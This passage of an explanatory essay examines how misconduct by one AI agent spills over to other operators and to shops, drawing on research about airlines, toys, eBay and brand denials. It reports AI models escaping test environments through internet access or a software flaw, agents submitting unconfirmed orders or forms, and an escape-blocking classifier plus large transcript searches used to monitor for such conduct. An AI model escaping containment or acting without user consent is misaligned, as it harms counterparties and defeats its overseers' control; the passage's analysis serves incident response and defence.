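These estimates are much less informative about how long spillover lasts. The toy data stop at the end of the first Christmas season after the recalls, so they can't show a recovery. The dairy figure is an average loss for the whole period after the scandal, so it doesn't show when buyers returned either. An operator planning for a scandal should therefore not assume that customers will come back after a few weeks without another incident, especially since Tirole's model gives a reason why short crackdowns fail to restore trust.

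### When rivals gain

A scandal can also send customers to competitors. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, examined airlines' share prices after crashes. Shares of rivals that flew many of the same routes as the crashed airline did better than shares of rivals that flew few of them. Evidently some passengers switched airlines while others flew less, and only airlines on the same routes could gain those who switched.

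Results for toys were also mixed. Freedman and colleagues found that a recall could raise or lower demand for other toys with the same brand or character, which may come from different manufacturers. They suggest that demand fell when the other toys closely resembled the recalled one, and that loyal buyers switched to other toys in the range when the resemblance was weaker.

If shops respond to an agent's misconduct by refusing only that agent, its users need another one, and the closest substitute gains most. If shops refuse all agents, the substitute's operator loses everything it sold through those shops. A well-behaved operator therefore has a strong interest in how narrowly shops restrict access, as well as in its own reputation.

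### Harm that the culprit's rating misses

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) studied eBay, where buyers rate sellers after a purchase. A buyer who had a bad experience with one seller was less likely to buy from anyone on eBay again. Many such buyers left no rating, so the seller's score didn't record their departure.

Suppose a seller makes 1,000 sales, and 600 buyers leave a positive rating, 4 leave a negative one and the rest leave none. The usual score is 600 out of 604, or 99.3%. Silence often means a buyer was unhappy, so Nosko and Tadelis divided the positive ratings by all sales, which gives 60% here. In an experiment, eBay used this measure to show some buyers better sellers in their search results, and those buyers were more likely to come back to the site.

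Agents could do the same kind of damage to one another. If an operator sends 5% of a shop's agent orders and its mistakes lead the shop to refuse all agents, other operators bear 95% of the lost business, which the careless operator doesn't take into account. A marketplace or payment company that serves many operators can correct for this by tracking whether shops and users keep using any agents after dealing with each operator's. This would reveal operators that get good ratings but drive people away from agents.

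### When to say "that wasn't us"

A well-behaved operator may want to announce that its agent had no part in another agent's scandal. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?*, tested such denials with consumers. A scandal was more likely to spill over to a competitor that resembled the brand involved. A denial helped if the scandal had already spilled over to the competitor but could backfire if it hadn't, plausibly because the denial introduced a suspicion that people didn't yet have.

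This turns the decision into a question of how many counterparties already suspect the operator. Write s for their share, g for what a denial gains at each of them, and c for what it costs at each of the others. A public denial is worthwhile if

s × g > (1 − s) × c, or s > c / (g + c).

Suppose a denial gains 6 points at a suspicious shop and loses 2 at an unsuspecting one. A public denial is then worthwhile only if more than 25% of shops are suspicious. If 40 out of 100 shops are suspicious, it gains 240 points and loses 120. If only 10 are, it gains 60 and loses 180, so the operator should answer those 10 privately, which keeps the gain of 60 and avoids the loss.

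The operator can estimate s from changes in how often each shop refuses its agent and from the questions that shops send, though a few extra refusals may be chance. It is quicker to ask a few regular counterparties whether they have changed their rules, but mentioning the scandal could itself raise their suspicion.

A denial is also dangerous if the operator hasn't yet checked its own records. When Anthropic reported the three break-ins in July, it called them a containment failure because the test environment had been left connected to the internet. It contrasted them with OpenAI's case, in which the models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also put part of the blame on its models' alignment. The original contrast may have been accurate, but it made the two companies' problems look less alike than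 they later appeared.

### What the operator should do

INSEAD Knowledge, discussing the Volkswagen research, advises firms that have long shared a reputation to have a plan for a scandal. An agent operator's plan could have four steps.

1. **Trace the action.** The operator searches its logs for the same kind of conduct, starting with agents that use the same model, tools or permissions as the culprit. The search should begin with a broad, cheap filter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some that had internet access. A second search covered about 481 million. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. It found the four known break-ins and no others as severe.

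2. **Tell those affected.** If the search finds a harmful action, the operator gives the counterparty the time, the page and the exact text or order, so that the counterparty can find and undo it. It shouldn't wait for its full report. A fault that has done no visible damage still needs a notice, because the recipient may know of consequences that the operator can't see.

3. **Revoke access.** The operator withdraws the permission that made the harm possible, such as submitting a form without asking the user, and leaves safe functions running. It also cancels any stolen or misused keys. Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar check on a shopping agent could stop an unapproved payment.

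4. **Publish what differs.** If suspicion has spread widely enough, the operator explains which model version it runs, what its agent can't do without the user's consent and what its search of the logs covered. It should also admit what its agent shares with the culprit. Pointing out real differences can help, as it did in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues.

Claims that a shop can verify are worth more than general assurances. A shop can easily check "Our agent never pays more than the amount the user signed" against its own orders, whereas the culprit could also say "We take safety seriously." The dairy exporters' experience shows the risk of relying on an official's approval alone.

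### What the counterparty should do

A shop that hears of misconduct should restrict the smallest group it can identify that plausibly shares the fault. Suppose it receives 1,000 agent orders a week, 500 of them from agents on the same model. Operator A sends 200 of those 500, including 50 that its users haven't confirmed. The fault makes 10% of those 50 unconfirmed orders harmful, compared with 1% of all the others. As before, the shop gains 1 from a good order and loses 20 from a harmful one.

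| What the shop refuses | Orders refused | Change in weekly result |
|---|---|---|
| A's unconfirmed orders | 50 | +55 |
| All of A's orders | 200 | −64 |
| All orders from agents on that model | 500 | −301 |
| All agents' orders | 1,000 | −696 |

Only the narrowest restriction leaves the shop better off than doing nothing. If the shop can't tell which orders users have confirmed, it is better off continuing to accept everything from A, whose overall rate of harm is 3.25%, and asking A to mark the confirmed orders.

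In the first days, however, the shop may not know whether the fault lies with A or with the model. Suppose that if the model is at fault, 10% of the other 450 orders from agents running on it are harmful too. Refusing all 450 is then worthwhile if the shop thinks the chance of a shared fault is above about 42%. So restricting every agent on the model can be right at first but wrong a week later, when other operators have searched their logs and found no similar problems.

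On the day it imposes the restriction, the shop should set a date to review it and write down what evidence would justify lifting it. The date has to allow time for harm to surface, since customers may take weeks to dispute a payment. Without a date, the restriction tends to stay because nobody in the shop has a reason to revisit it.

The shop should also keep accepting a small random sample of orders from the restricted group, limited to cheap goods. If it accepts 62 orders and none is harmful, it can be about 95% confident that the group's rate of harmful orders is below the shop's limit of 4.76%. But a group with a true rate of 1% would pass this test only 54% of the time. Allowing up to one harmful order in a sample of 98 gives the same protection and lets such a group pass 74% of the time. If the group's rate is still 10%, the shop would lose about 108 times its profit on one good order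 over the 98 orders, or less if the goods are cheap.

An operator should include its usual mix of orders in this sample. If it includes only its safest orders, the shop will lift the restriction based on evidence that doesn't apply to the others. The shop should expect confidence to return gradually, as it did among the AI agents in Chen's password game.

### Where milk, cars and toys are poor guides

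Agents can repeat a mistake much faster than people discover it. A service that submits 1,000 forms a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong would send about eight bad forms in the 81 days that Anthropic took to inform the Philadelphia police. If every form on one popular website triggered the same fault, the service could send thousands of bad forms in an afternoon. Unlike a toy shop, which can wait for a recall notice, a counterparty may therefore need an emergency limit that takes effect within minutes.

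A faulty AI model can also be fixed faster than a faulty toy, because a developer that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer overnight. Freedman and colleagues report that 78% of the toys recalled in 2007 were no longer on sale, but many were probably still in people's homes. News of an incident may also concern software that is no longer in use. This was the case with the break-in Anthropic found in August, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. A shop should ask whether any agent it deals with still runs the version at fault.

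Shared models also make innocence harder to establish. An operator with a perfect record may be running the same faulty model as the culprit and just not have encountered the web page that triggers the fault. Suspicion of that operator may therefore be deserved, whereas the losses of the uncontaminated dairies measure undeserved suspicion, because their milk was safe whatever their competitors had sold.

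It can also be hard to tell where something came from. A shopper can read "Made in China" on a box, although Freedman and colleagues note that many people don't know which company makes a particular brand. The tip that the Philadelphia site received in July had no such label. The site could ask all visitors to prove who they are, but a witness who is afraid of a killer may give information only anonymously, so a rule meant to keep out agents would also silence some of the people the police built the site for.
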